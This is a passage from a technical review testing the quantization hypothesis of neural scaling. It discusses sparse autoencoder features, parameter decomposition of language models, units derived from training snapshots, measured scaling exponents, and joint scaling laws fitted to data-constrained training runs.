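Neither QDG's clusters nor the neuron communities of Shilov and colleagues meet all these conditions. Several other methods describe each prediction as a combination of units, which suits the quantization hypothesis because most tokens should be polygenic under it.

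### Sparse autoencoder features

At each token, the activity of a model's layer is a list of numbers, a few thousand in a large model. If every concept needed its own dimension, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could represent only 4,000 concepts. Many researchers think that models get around this limit by superposition, in which each concept has its own direction in the space and the directions overlap slightly. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for far more than 4,000 directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. The overlap causes some interference, which is tolerable if few concepts are present at once. Superposition also means that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

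A sparse autoencoder, the tool Marks and colleagues used to trace circuits, tries to recover the separate directions. It approximates the activity $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\,d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, $f_i(h) \ge 0$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $b$ is a constant. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity so that most features are off at any given token.

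Features look a lot like quanta, in that there are many of them, each is useful only occasionally, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a feature. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer elements. A concept typically got its own feature once its frequency in the text was around one over the number of features in use. If use frequencies follow the hypothesis's power law, the rarest of $n$ units has a frequency proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$. With the Pythia value of 0.083 for $\alpha$, this is $n^{-1.083}$, which is hard to tell apart from $1/n$.

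However, this is the order in which the autoencoder learned the elements, and Claude had finished training before the autoencoder started. A feature for a common element reduces the reconstruction error more often than one for a rare element, so a small dictionary should contain the common ones even if the language model had learned all the elements at the same time. Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all. To say anything about quanta, one would have to compare the order in which elements enter the dictionary with the order in which the language model learned to use them.

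### Features that split

A larger dictionary adds rarer concepts and also divides the concepts that a smaller one already had. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that a smaller dictionary had one feature for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, while a larger dictionary had three.

The penalty on activity encourages this. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" in two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1 when the text mentions a dog. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction reconstructs the activity perfectly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. An autoencoder with enough features therefore tends to learn one narrow feature for each animal,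 and the general "animal" feature may disappear even though the model itself uses it.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how often features split in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes. Of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000, 57 per cent had more than one close counterpart in a dictionary of 32,000.

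A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that the broad feature and the narrow ones are all real, at different levels of a hierarchy. That may be true, but then the number of features and their frequencies depend on the size of the dictionary, so nobody could use them to count a model's quanta or measure $\alpha$.

### Curves and circles

The problem is worse when a model represents a quantity instead of a category. Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that several language models represent the days of the week on a circle, in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can describe it.

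QDG had found a cluster for line breaks in fixed-width text that looked like a quantum, which makes them an especially awkward case. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break. As this count rises, the model's activity moves along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The winding makes different counts easier to tell apart than they would be on a straight line. The model represents the usual line length on another curve. Later attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that they match best when the count is slightly short of the line length. The model uses this match to estimate how many characters are left, and compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

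About ten features cover the curve that represents the character count. Each responds most strongly to a certain range of counts and overlaps with its neighbours, so a count between two peaks activates both features. It would be odd to call these ten features quanta, because a finer dictionary could divide the same curve into more pieces. One could instead call the whole counting mechanism a quantum and ask whether the model learned it abruptly. But a curve can also improve gradually, at first separating only short lines from long ones and later separating 40 characters from 42. Researchers could test whether learning was abrupt or gradual by measuring how finely the curve separates counts in a series of training snapshots.

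Curves might even stop an autoencoder from reaching the rare features. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, published a theory of this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds* (2025), of which Michaud is an author. Suppose that the $i$-th most common object in the model's activity, which may be a curve or a surface, has frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that covering it with $n_i$ dictionary entries leaves an error proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. For a dictionary of fixed size $m$, the total error $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$ is smallest when

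$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, a few entries are enough for each object, and the number of objects the dictionary covers grows in proportion to $m$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it is always better to use many entries to cover the common objects more finely, and the number covered grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about six times as many objects. $\beta$ should be large for the character count, because a simple curve takes few entries to cover, but it could be small for surfaces with many dimensions. It is still unclear which case describes real autoencoders.

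### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders describe the activity that a model's computation produces, while parameter decomposition divides up the weights that do the computing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters. The network should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

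Every component in this version was as large as the network itself, which made the method very expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the large components with small pieces of each weight matrix $W$, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad Wx \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in the input $x$ and adds a proportional amount of $u_c$ to the output, so it adds nothing when $v_c \cdot x$ is zero. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition. A token can use any number of subcomponents. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to transformers and recovered the induction heads of a toy model.

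Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed all of a language model's parameters except those that convert tokens into vectors and back. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they had trained it on part of The Pile. In their method, VPD, a separate network estimates which subcomponents matter for each token. VPD switches the others off, fully or partly, in many combinations, including ones chosen to disrupt the prediction as much as possible. Training adjusts the subcomponents to preserve the prediction under these changes.

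Requiring only that the prediction survive when all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are off would miss pairs that cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, even though removing either one would change the prediction. The stricter requirement also discourages splitting one mechanism into many. If the method replaced a mechanism with ten narrow near-copies and marked only one of them as important for each token, switching the other nine partly back on would make the output far too large.

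The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205, or about 2 per cent, were used for each token. This fits the idea that most tokens are polygenic, but 205 is not a count of quanta, because a mechanism that passes through several matrices needs at least one subcomponent in each. With 24 matrices, the average is only eight or nine subcomponents per matrix.

Some of the subcomponents have clear causal roles. Two in the second layer together direct attention to the last few tokens in several heads at once. They are important on 97 per cent and nearly 100 per cent of tokens. Removing one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, but removing any other subcomponent of the same matrix had little effect. Attending to the previous token is the first step of the induction circuit, which researchers usually describe in terms of individual heads. If one mechanism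 can be spread over many heads, it is less surprising that the set of heads behind copying changes during training.

In another example, the original model gives a closing bracket, ">", a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v", and removing two subcomponents lowers this to 0.046. The model still predicts the bracket with all but 14 subcomponents switched off, but not if an adversary can switch some of the others partly back on. For the similar prediction after "< u", a set chosen to withstand such interference had 162 members. The number of units a prediction uses therefore depends heavily on how one defines which units it needs.

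Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes to make the model predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon, as in a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. They acknowledged that they had picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave better results.

### Do the parts survive a second run?

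The best evidence that VPD's parts are not just an artefact is that the number it used barely changed when the number available did. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, twice and four times the usual number of available subcomponents, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, counting those active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. No other method discussed here has shown such a stable count.

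The members of the list are much less stable than its length. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same trained model with different random seeds, found the most similar counterpart for each part, and averaged the cosines, where 1 means an identical direction:

| What is compared | Average similarity to best match |
|---|---|
| Directions that VPD subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Directions that VPD subcomponents write | 0.48 |
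| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoder features, one layer at a time | 0.81 |
| Transcoder features, across layers | 0.61 |

The similarity is far above chance but far below what one fixed set of parts would produce. Transcoders score higher when trained the usual way, on each layer's activity. When they train on the model's final output, as VPD does, their scores fall to 0.44 and 0.35.

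Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different decompositions may describe a network's computation equally well. If so, no list of weight components is the only correct list of quanta, even if every run finds the same number of components. The components from two runs might still match in function, for example if each component in one run matters for the same tokens as some component in the other. Comparing the components' directions doesn't test for this kind of match.

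The low similarity also weakens their evidence that VPD rarely splits anything. Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest. But "close" meant a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is about the average for the best match between two runs, so many subcomponents may have had no close match at all.

The important subcomponents also don't reproduce the model completely. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with some estimated importance for each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. If networks learn rare quanta last, as the hypothesis holds, those quanta may account for most of the lost improvement. The decomposition also fails against a persistent enough adversary, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some of these failures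 are harmless. They also note that subcomponents' effects vary by degree, whereas the method mostly sorts subcomponents into important and unimportant ones. Sparse, all-or-nothing use is therefore partly an assumption of the method.

It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They showed a language model four passages that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. With VPD's parts, it chose correctly 20 per cent of the time for Gemma and 22 per cent for Qwen, about the 20 per cent expected from guessing. With parts from their own method, it chose correctly 62 and 57 per cent of the time.

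Their method learns a dictionary of features for the model's activity while dividing the weights, and ties each part of the matrix to one feature. It also learns from the output of the matrix instead of the output of the whole model, which gives a clearer signal in deep networks. Removing the parts it found in the Qwen matrix affected the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

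They then divided all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They found that some parts matched the known steps of a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To answer "Mary", the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice and suppress it. Removing one pair of parts largely stopped the attention pattern behind the suppression.

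These parts are easier to understand, but they are less useful for testing the hypothesis. Cao and colleagues chose the number of parts in advance, and in their main comparison they also set the average number active on each token to 32, so neither number is a finding about the model. They also left out the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. In VPD, that requirement is the main protection against splitting.

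### Skills that share neurons

*On the creation of narrow AI*, the source of the composite parity task, describes attempts to turn a general network into a small specialised one by deleting the components that the wanted skill did not need. Skills often could not be cleanly separated this way, because the neurons behind one skill also take part in others. Deleting components could still work better than distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The paper also tests a training penalty that moves the wanted skill into fewer components while the network unlearns other skills.

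The hypothesis is compatible with shared neurons, because under superposition two skills can use different directions in the activation space of the same neurons and hardly affect each other. But sharing complicates the causal test. Removing the neurons behind one skill will damage others, so a clean test has to remove a direction or a part of the weights instead. Sharing also casts doubt on the scaling law's assumption that each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters. If skills share parameters, the number of additional parameters a new skill needs depends on what the network can reuse.

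### Units from a training run

All these decompositions start from a finished model, so they do not show when the model learned each part. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* instead derives candidate units from snapshots taken during training, and defines each unit by the predictions it helps with, regardless of where it is in the weights. The researchers trained a three-layer transformer with about 29,000 parameters to write numbers in words, such as "forty two thousand seventeen" for 42017. They trained it on 300 numbers of up to six digits.

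They then estimated how much each stretch of training had helped each prediction. To a first approximation, this is the learning rate multiplied by the product of two gradients, one for that prediction and one for the whole training set. For each layer, they approximated the result with a small number of units:

$$P(e,t) = \Lambda_t\,\langle \nabla L_e, \nabla L_{\text{train}}\rangle \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t)$$

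Here $\Lambda_t$ is the learning rate summed over interval $t$. The number $a_q(e)$ is 1 if prediction $e$ uses unit $q$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\rho_q(t)$ is the progress on that unit during the interval. For instance, if "forty" in 346 and "sixty" in 562 both improve between steps 300 and 500, they probably share a unit. If "forty" improves again later with a different set of words, it can also belong to a second unit, which QDG would not allow.

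The method adds units one by one until the next would explain less than 3 per cent of the variation in its layer. This gave 13 candidates, which the researchers used to build a smaller model with 35.7 per cent of the transformer's parameters. The two models chose the same next word 84.7 per cent of the time when both were given the correct preceding words. When they had to write out an entire number without being given the correct earlier words, the smaller model was right 45.7 per cent of the time and the original 70.3 per cent. Their single-word accuracies of 86.3 and 93.1 per cent would produce about this gap if errors are independent and an answer takes about five steps.

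Three of the candidates made nearly all their progress before the first saved snapshot. The others did so in separate periods between about steps 250 and 1,500 of a 5,000-step run. The method does not force progress to be sudden, so this is some evidence that learning was fairly abrupt. The candidates learned later also tended to be less in demand and more complex, as the paper's theory predicts.

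However, the method requires each prediction either to use a unit or not, and it does not allow negative progress. About a fifth of the measured effects were negative, meaning that training had made a prediction worse. With these restrictions, the 13 candidates explained 45 to 53 per cent of the variation, depending on the layer, compared with 75 to 79 per cent for a standard decomposition with the same number of parts but no such restrictions.

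The count of 13 also depends partly on the researchers' choice of threshold. Lowering it from 3 to 1 per cent gave 22 candidates from the same training run. For each of the 13, the researchers looked for a simple description of when it is active, such as "the number has a hundreds digit". For six of them, they found a description that met their standard for a good one, a score of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

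So far, the researchers have run causal tests only on the smaller model. Cutting the four connections between its units lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, but the original transformer might work differently. They have not yet checked whether another run would produce the same units or applied the method to natural language, where there is no known procedure to compare the results with.

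One finding suggests how a list of units could still be useful. No part of the smaller model reliably handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the original transformer generalised worst on such numbers. The researchers wrote a short program for the task, divided it into 20 units, and trained a network with that structure. They then used that network's intermediate results as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent overall, and from 61.7 to 89.0 per cent on numbers with internal zeros. Because the researchers defined the 20 units themselves, the improvement does not show that transformers find the same units unaided. They have not yet repeated the experiment with other seeds, or with scrambled targets to test whether the targets' content matters.

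### What happens to the search as models grow

How feasible it is to list a model's quanta depends on which ones larger models add. Michaud and colleagues assumed that they add ever rarer ones. With the Pythia exponent, a model ten times as large would have ten times as many quanta, and the rarest would occur about one-twelfth as often. An investigator would need about 12 times as much text to collect the same number of examples of it, and running the model on each token would take about ten times as much computation. Collecting the examples would therefore take around 120 times as much computation, not counting any increase in the computation needed for the decomposition.

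Rare units are already a problem in small models. Bushnaq and colleagues generated labels for only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, because the others were active too rarely to label reliably. A method could also miss a rare unit without any visible effect on its overall accuracy, since each one contributes so little to the average loss. A decomposition that reproduces 99 per cent of a model's performance therefore can't rule out a dangerous skill, because the skill could be in the remaining 1 per cent.

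Larger models might instead add mechanisms that are useful quite often but are too complex, or depend on too many other skills, for smaller models to learn. Those would be easier to find, because a mechanism that helps with one token in a thousand comes up about a thousand times in a million tokens, however large the model is. Researchers could run a small and a large model on the same text, collect the tokens on which the large one does much better, and look there for new mechanisms. These might be harder to understand, since a mechanism that needs a large model probably has many parts.

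Both things may well happen, since rare tokens and tokens that need a long context both came late in Wang and colleagues' study. To find out which matters more, researchers could decompose models of several sizes trained on the same text and check how often the larger ones use their additional units. They would first need a method that finds the same units when run twice on the same model.

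## Testing the predicted exponents and the joint scaling law

Researchers can test part of the hypothesis without a list of quanta, by checking the relation that the simple model predicts between the exponents for data and parameters:

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_N+1}$$

The data exponent should therefore always be the smaller of the two. But when the exponents are small, the predicted difference is only about $\alpha_N^2$, or roughly 0.006 for the Pythia models, so the test requires precise measurements.

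### Measured exponents

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the first widely used exponents for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted a new law to more than 400 training runs. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built using its results. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed much of the Chinchilla data from a figure in the 2022 paper, found that the published law fitted the data poorly, and re-estimated the exponents.

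| Source of the exponents | Measured $\alpha_N$ | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, from Michaud and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 (training steps) |

Kaplan and colleagues' exponents and the refitted Chinchilla exponents both contradict the prediction, because the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent. The Pythia exponents are in the predicted order, but the one for training steps is well below the predicted value. Only the published Chinchilla fit comes close to the prediction, and it did not hold up when others examined the data.

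Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from a range of earlier studies. In most of the measurements by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, the exponent for data was smaller than the exponent for parameters, as predicted. Overall, Michaud's team judged the evidence too messy to support or contradict their model.

One reason for the mess is the floor, the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss without a floor, and the Pythia exponents seem to come from the same kind of fit. The Chinchilla law includes one. If the reducible loss follows a power law, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is

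$$-\alpha_N\,\frac{L-L_\infty}{L}$$

If $\alpha_N$ is 0.35 and a quarter of the loss is reducible, the slope of total loss against model size on a log-log plot is about −0.09. Exponents of 0.08 and 0.35 can therefore describe much the same curve.

The prediction is about reducible loss, so exponents fitted without a floor do not test it directly. Suppose the true $\alpha_N$ is 0.35 and leaving out the floor shrinks both exponents by the same factor. The fitted data exponent should then be 74 per cent of the fitted parameter exponent. For Pythia, this lowers the predicted data exponent from 0.077 to 0.061, just above the measured range. For Kaplan and colleagues, it lowers the prediction from 0.071 to 0.056, which makes the disagreement worse.

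The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, also matters. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. A snapshot from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than the final model from a shorter run that ended at the same step. The Pythia exponents for training steps come from such snapshots.

Even small changes to the data being fitted can shift the exponents a lot. When Xu and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to 20 combinations of model size and dataset size, the exponents were 0.52 for parameters and 0.29 for data. Without the five runs on the largest dataset, they were 0.48 and 0.19, and the estimated loss floor fell from 2.11 to 1.63 nats. The same formula gave exponents of 1.16 and 0.46 when fitted to another group's results. All three pairs are in the predicted order, but the exponents are too unstable to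 be good evidence.

A clear mismatch would not refute discrete learning either. On multitask sparse parity, networks learn each subtask abruptly, yet the exponent for training steps was 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29. The Domino model, in which networks learn one skill after another, predicts equal exponents for steps and parameters. This would fit the refitted Chinchilla exponents, but not the other two mismatches.

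### When parameters and data are both limited

A second problem is that the simple model treats parameters and data as separate limits. Under this model, the number of quanta a network learns is the smaller of the number it has room for and the number with enough examples in the data, so only the scarcer resource would affect the loss.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues show that the loss does not depend only on the scarcer resource. Their smallest model, with 72 million parameters, had a loss of 3.62 nats after training on their smallest dataset, with 100 million tokens. Making the model 20 times as large lowered the loss by 0.28 nats. Training the small model on four times as much data lowered it by about 0.27 nats. If only the scarcer resource mattered, at most one of these changes could have helped.

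Larger networks also learn from fewer samples, even on multitask sparse parity. One plausible reason is that a wide network starts with more random neurons, so it is more likely to have some whose weights already slightly favour the right bits. The number of examples needed to learn a quantum then depends on the size of the network, whereas the simple model assumes it is constant.

Michaud's 2026 essay proposes a joint law in which both resources always matter. Let $n_N$ be the number of quanta that the network has room for, which is proportional to $N$, and let $n_D$ be the number that the data allow, which is proportional to $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. Instead of taking the smaller number, the joint law adds their reciprocals:

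$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n_N} + \frac{1}{n_D}$$

If the network has room for 1,000 quanta and the data allow 1,000, the network learns 500. If the data allow 10,000, it learns 909. Since the reducible loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, substituting for $n$ and absorbing the constants into $A$ and $B$ gives

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{D^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the loss floor. The second term vanishes with unlimited data and the first with unlimited parameters, and each case leaves one of the simple model's two laws.

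The hypothesis implies these limits, given the usual assumptions, but not the rule of adding reciprocals. Xu and colleagues describe the formula as a smooth interpolation between the two limits, and many other formulas have the same limits.

The Chinchilla law is instead a sum of separate terms:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Increasing the data from $D_1$ to $D_2$ reduces this loss by $B(D_1^{-\beta} - D_2^{-\beta})$. This reduction does not depend on $N$, so a tiny model should benefit as much as a huge one. Under the joint law, however, more data helps a small model less, because its lack of capacity accounts for most of the loss.

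The two laws imply fairly similar ways to allocate a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and data at about the same rate. Minimising the joint law gives $D \propto N^{1+\alpha}$. With the Pythia value of 0.083 for $\alpha$, a model ten times as large should get about 12 times as much data. Measurements of the best allocation would have to be very precise to distinguish this from equal growth.

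### Comparing the laws on repeated data

Xu and colleagues tested the joint law in a setting where data are scarce but compute is not. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens of web text. They repeated the text many times during training, up to 64 in the best runs.

Repetition can lead a model to memorise its training text, so the researchers used strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters towards zero. For each of the 20 combinations, they tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of repetitions to find the lowest loss achievable with a given model size and dataset. Without this tuning, the effect of a badly chosen setting could be mistaken for a limit on what the model could learn.

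The benefit of more data depended on model size. Increasing the data from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowered the loss by about 0.27 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 nats for the largest. The fitted Chinchilla law gives a reduction of 0.35 nats at every size.

The researchers also introduced a more flexible version of the joint law, which they named SoftQ:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{D^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

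In their experiments, $D$ counts each token once, however often the model sees it. The extra parameter $\rho$ determines how sharply one limit takes over from the other. If capacity and data would each allow 1,000 quanta, the network learns 500 when $\rho$ is 1, which is the original joint law. It learns about 420 when $\rho$ is 0.8, and nearly 1,000 when $\rho$ is very large, which matches the earlier rule that only the scarcer resource matters.

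For comparison, they included a law from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who had adapted the Chinchilla formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* to give repeated tokens and excess parameters less weight. They fitted each law to all 20 results, then fitted it again without the five runs on 400 million tokens and used it to predict those. Finally, they fitted the laws to a second set of results, from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in nats:

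| Law | Adjustable numbers | Error on all 20 results | Error predicting the 400-million-token runs | Error on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.0265 | 0.0311 | 0.0404 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.0233 | 0.0325 | 0.0330 |
| Joint law from the 2026 essay | 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0150 | 0.0238 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0079 |

The original joint law had less than half the error of the Chinchilla law on the 20 results, with one fewer adjustable number. SoftQ did better still. The predictions are stronger evidence than the fits, because a flexible formula can fit known results well and still predict badly. But the predictions only reach datasets a third larger than the largest one used for fitting, and frontier models train on many thousands of times more text.

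For the 400-million-token runs, the Chinchilla law predicted a loss that was 0.060 nats too low for the smallest model and 0.017 and 0.014 nats too high for the two largest. It therefore overestimated the benefit of the extra data for a small model and underestimated it for a large one. The original joint law predicted a loss 0.029 nats too high for the smallest model. SoftQ's predictions were within 0.01 nats of the actual loss at every model size.

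Little further improvement is possible on these data, because random variation between runs may account for much of SoftQ's remaining error. With 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, one run had a loss of 3.340 nats, while the average over five seeds was 3.347.

The choice of law affects estimates of how much data a training method can save. Xu and colleagues estimated the saving from also training models on text with some of the tokens hidden. At 400 million tokens, the improvement was equivalent to having 29 per cent more data under SoftQ and 43 per cent more under the original joint law.

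### Why a better fit does not show that learning is discrete

These results are good evidence that the effects of parameters and data are coupled, but not that networks learn in quanta, because the same formula can describe a network that learns everything gradually.

Suppose a network has learned part of every skill, and the part of the $k$-th skill that is still missing is $k/(k+n)$. The skill at position $n$ is then half-learned and the one at position $n/3$ is three-quarters learned. As $n$ grows, every skill improves smoothly. If the use frequencies are proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, with $\alpha$ below 1, the reducible loss is

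$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k\,\frac{k}{k+n} \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

for large $n$. This is the same power law as for discrete quanta, with a different constant. If $n$ depends on parameters and data in the same way as before, the joint law follows too, although no skill is ever all-or-nothing.

Coupled laws are also older than the hypothesis. Kaplan and colleagues proposed this one in 2020, without assuming that knowledge comes in pieces:

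$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $N_c$ and $D_c$ are constants. If its exponents obey the relation $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(\alpha_N+1)$, this is SoftQ with no floor and with $\rho$ equal to $1+\alpha$. At the other extreme, setting $\rho$ equal to $\alpha$ turns SoftQ into the Chinchilla formula with the same relation between its exponents. The fitted value of $\rho$ lay between these extremes for both sets of results. It evidently describes how the two resources interact, which is a separate question from whether learning is discrete.

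Xu and colleagues did not include Kaplan and colleagues' law in their comparison. They also built the predicted relation between the exponents into both the joint law and SoftQ, so the good fit does not show that the relation is correct. A more direct test would let the data exponent vary freely in a coupled law and check whether its best-fit value is close to the predicted one.

The fitted constants give a further reason for caution. According to the hypothesis, $\alpha$ describes how often text requires different skills, so it should be similar for models trained on similar text. Both sets of results used text from the same large collection, DCLM, but the constants are very different:

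| SoftQ constant | Xu and colleagues' results | The same, without the 400-million-token runs | Kim and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| $\rho$ | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.45 |
| Floor $E$ (nats) | 0.31 | about 0 | 2.44 |

A floor near zero would mean that a large enough model could predict web text almost perfectly, which is not credible. The fit apparently has trouble separating the floor from $\alpha$, since a low floor with a small exponent and a high floor with a large exponent produce similar curves over a narrow range. SoftQ can therefore be useful for predicting loss even though its constants are weak evidence about the distribution of skills. Taken literally, the constants from the first set of results imply that halving the reducible loss requires about 130 times as many parameters, while those from the second imply only about three times as many.

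### Do more capable architectures scale better?

The hypothesis also suggests why one architecture might scale better than another. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to explain the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model that combines two kinds of layer. A quarter of the layers use attention, as in a transformer. The rest are recurrent, meaning they carry a fixed-size memory through the text and update it at every token.

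Attention is good at looking up earlier tokens but bad at tracking a long series of changes. Recurrent layers can track changes, but their limited memory makes exact recall difficult. One test required both abilities: a short program assigned several variables to positions in a list of zeros and ones and repeatedly swapped the variables, and the model then had to give the entry at one variable's position. With 128 swaps, a small transformer was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, while a purely recurrent model scored 64 per cent and a hybrid 100 per cent. Merrill and colleagues also proved, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that hybrids can express this task in general and that neither of the other architectures can.

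The hybrid was also better at predicting ordinary text. It reached the same loss on web pages as Olmo 3, a similar transformer, with 35 per cent fewer training tokens. The reason is not obvious, because ordinary text rarely involves tracking 128 swaps.

To explain the improvement, Merrill and colleagues added one idea to the simple model, which is that an architecture can express some quanta but not others. They assumed that each quantum is inexpressible with probability $\epsilon$, regardless of how often it is useful. A network may still learn an inexpressible quantum approximately, for example by storing the answers to common cases. However, this may take more parameters ($C'$ instead of $C$) and more examples ($T'$ instead of $T$), and it may reduce the loss by less ($\Delta'$ instead of $\Delta$). If $L_0$ is the loss on a sample whose quantum the network lacks, the floor is

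$$L_\infty = L_0 - (1-\epsilon)\Delta - \epsilon\Delta'$$

and the reducible loss is proportional to

$$(L_0-L_\infty)\,\bigl(C+\epsilon(C'-C)\bigr)^{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

when parameters are the limit, or to

$$\left[(1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\,T^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}} + \epsilon\,\Delta'\,T'^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}}\right] D^{-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}}$$

when data are. A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\epsilon$, which lowers the whole curve but leaves the exponents unchanged. The case where a network cannot learn some quanta at all, and only the floor rises, is the special case $\Delta' = 0$.

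For example, suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.4 and that a tenth of the quanta are inexpressible and need ten times as many parameters and examples, but are just as useful once learned. The average quantum then takes 1.9 times as many parameters, which raises the reducible loss by 29 per cent when parameters limit performance. When data limit performance, the reducible loss rises by 9 per cent.

### A test or an explanation after the fact?

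To compare the architectures, Merrill and colleagues trained each at seven sizes, up to about a billion parameters, and measured the loss after five different amounts of data. They reduced the learning rate to zero before each measurement, which avoids the problem with unfinished runs. They then fitted the Chinchilla law to the 35 results for each architecture:

| Architecture | $\alpha_N$ (95% interval) | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent (95% interval) |
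|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.34) | 0.20 | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.30) |
| Hybrid | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.18 | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) |
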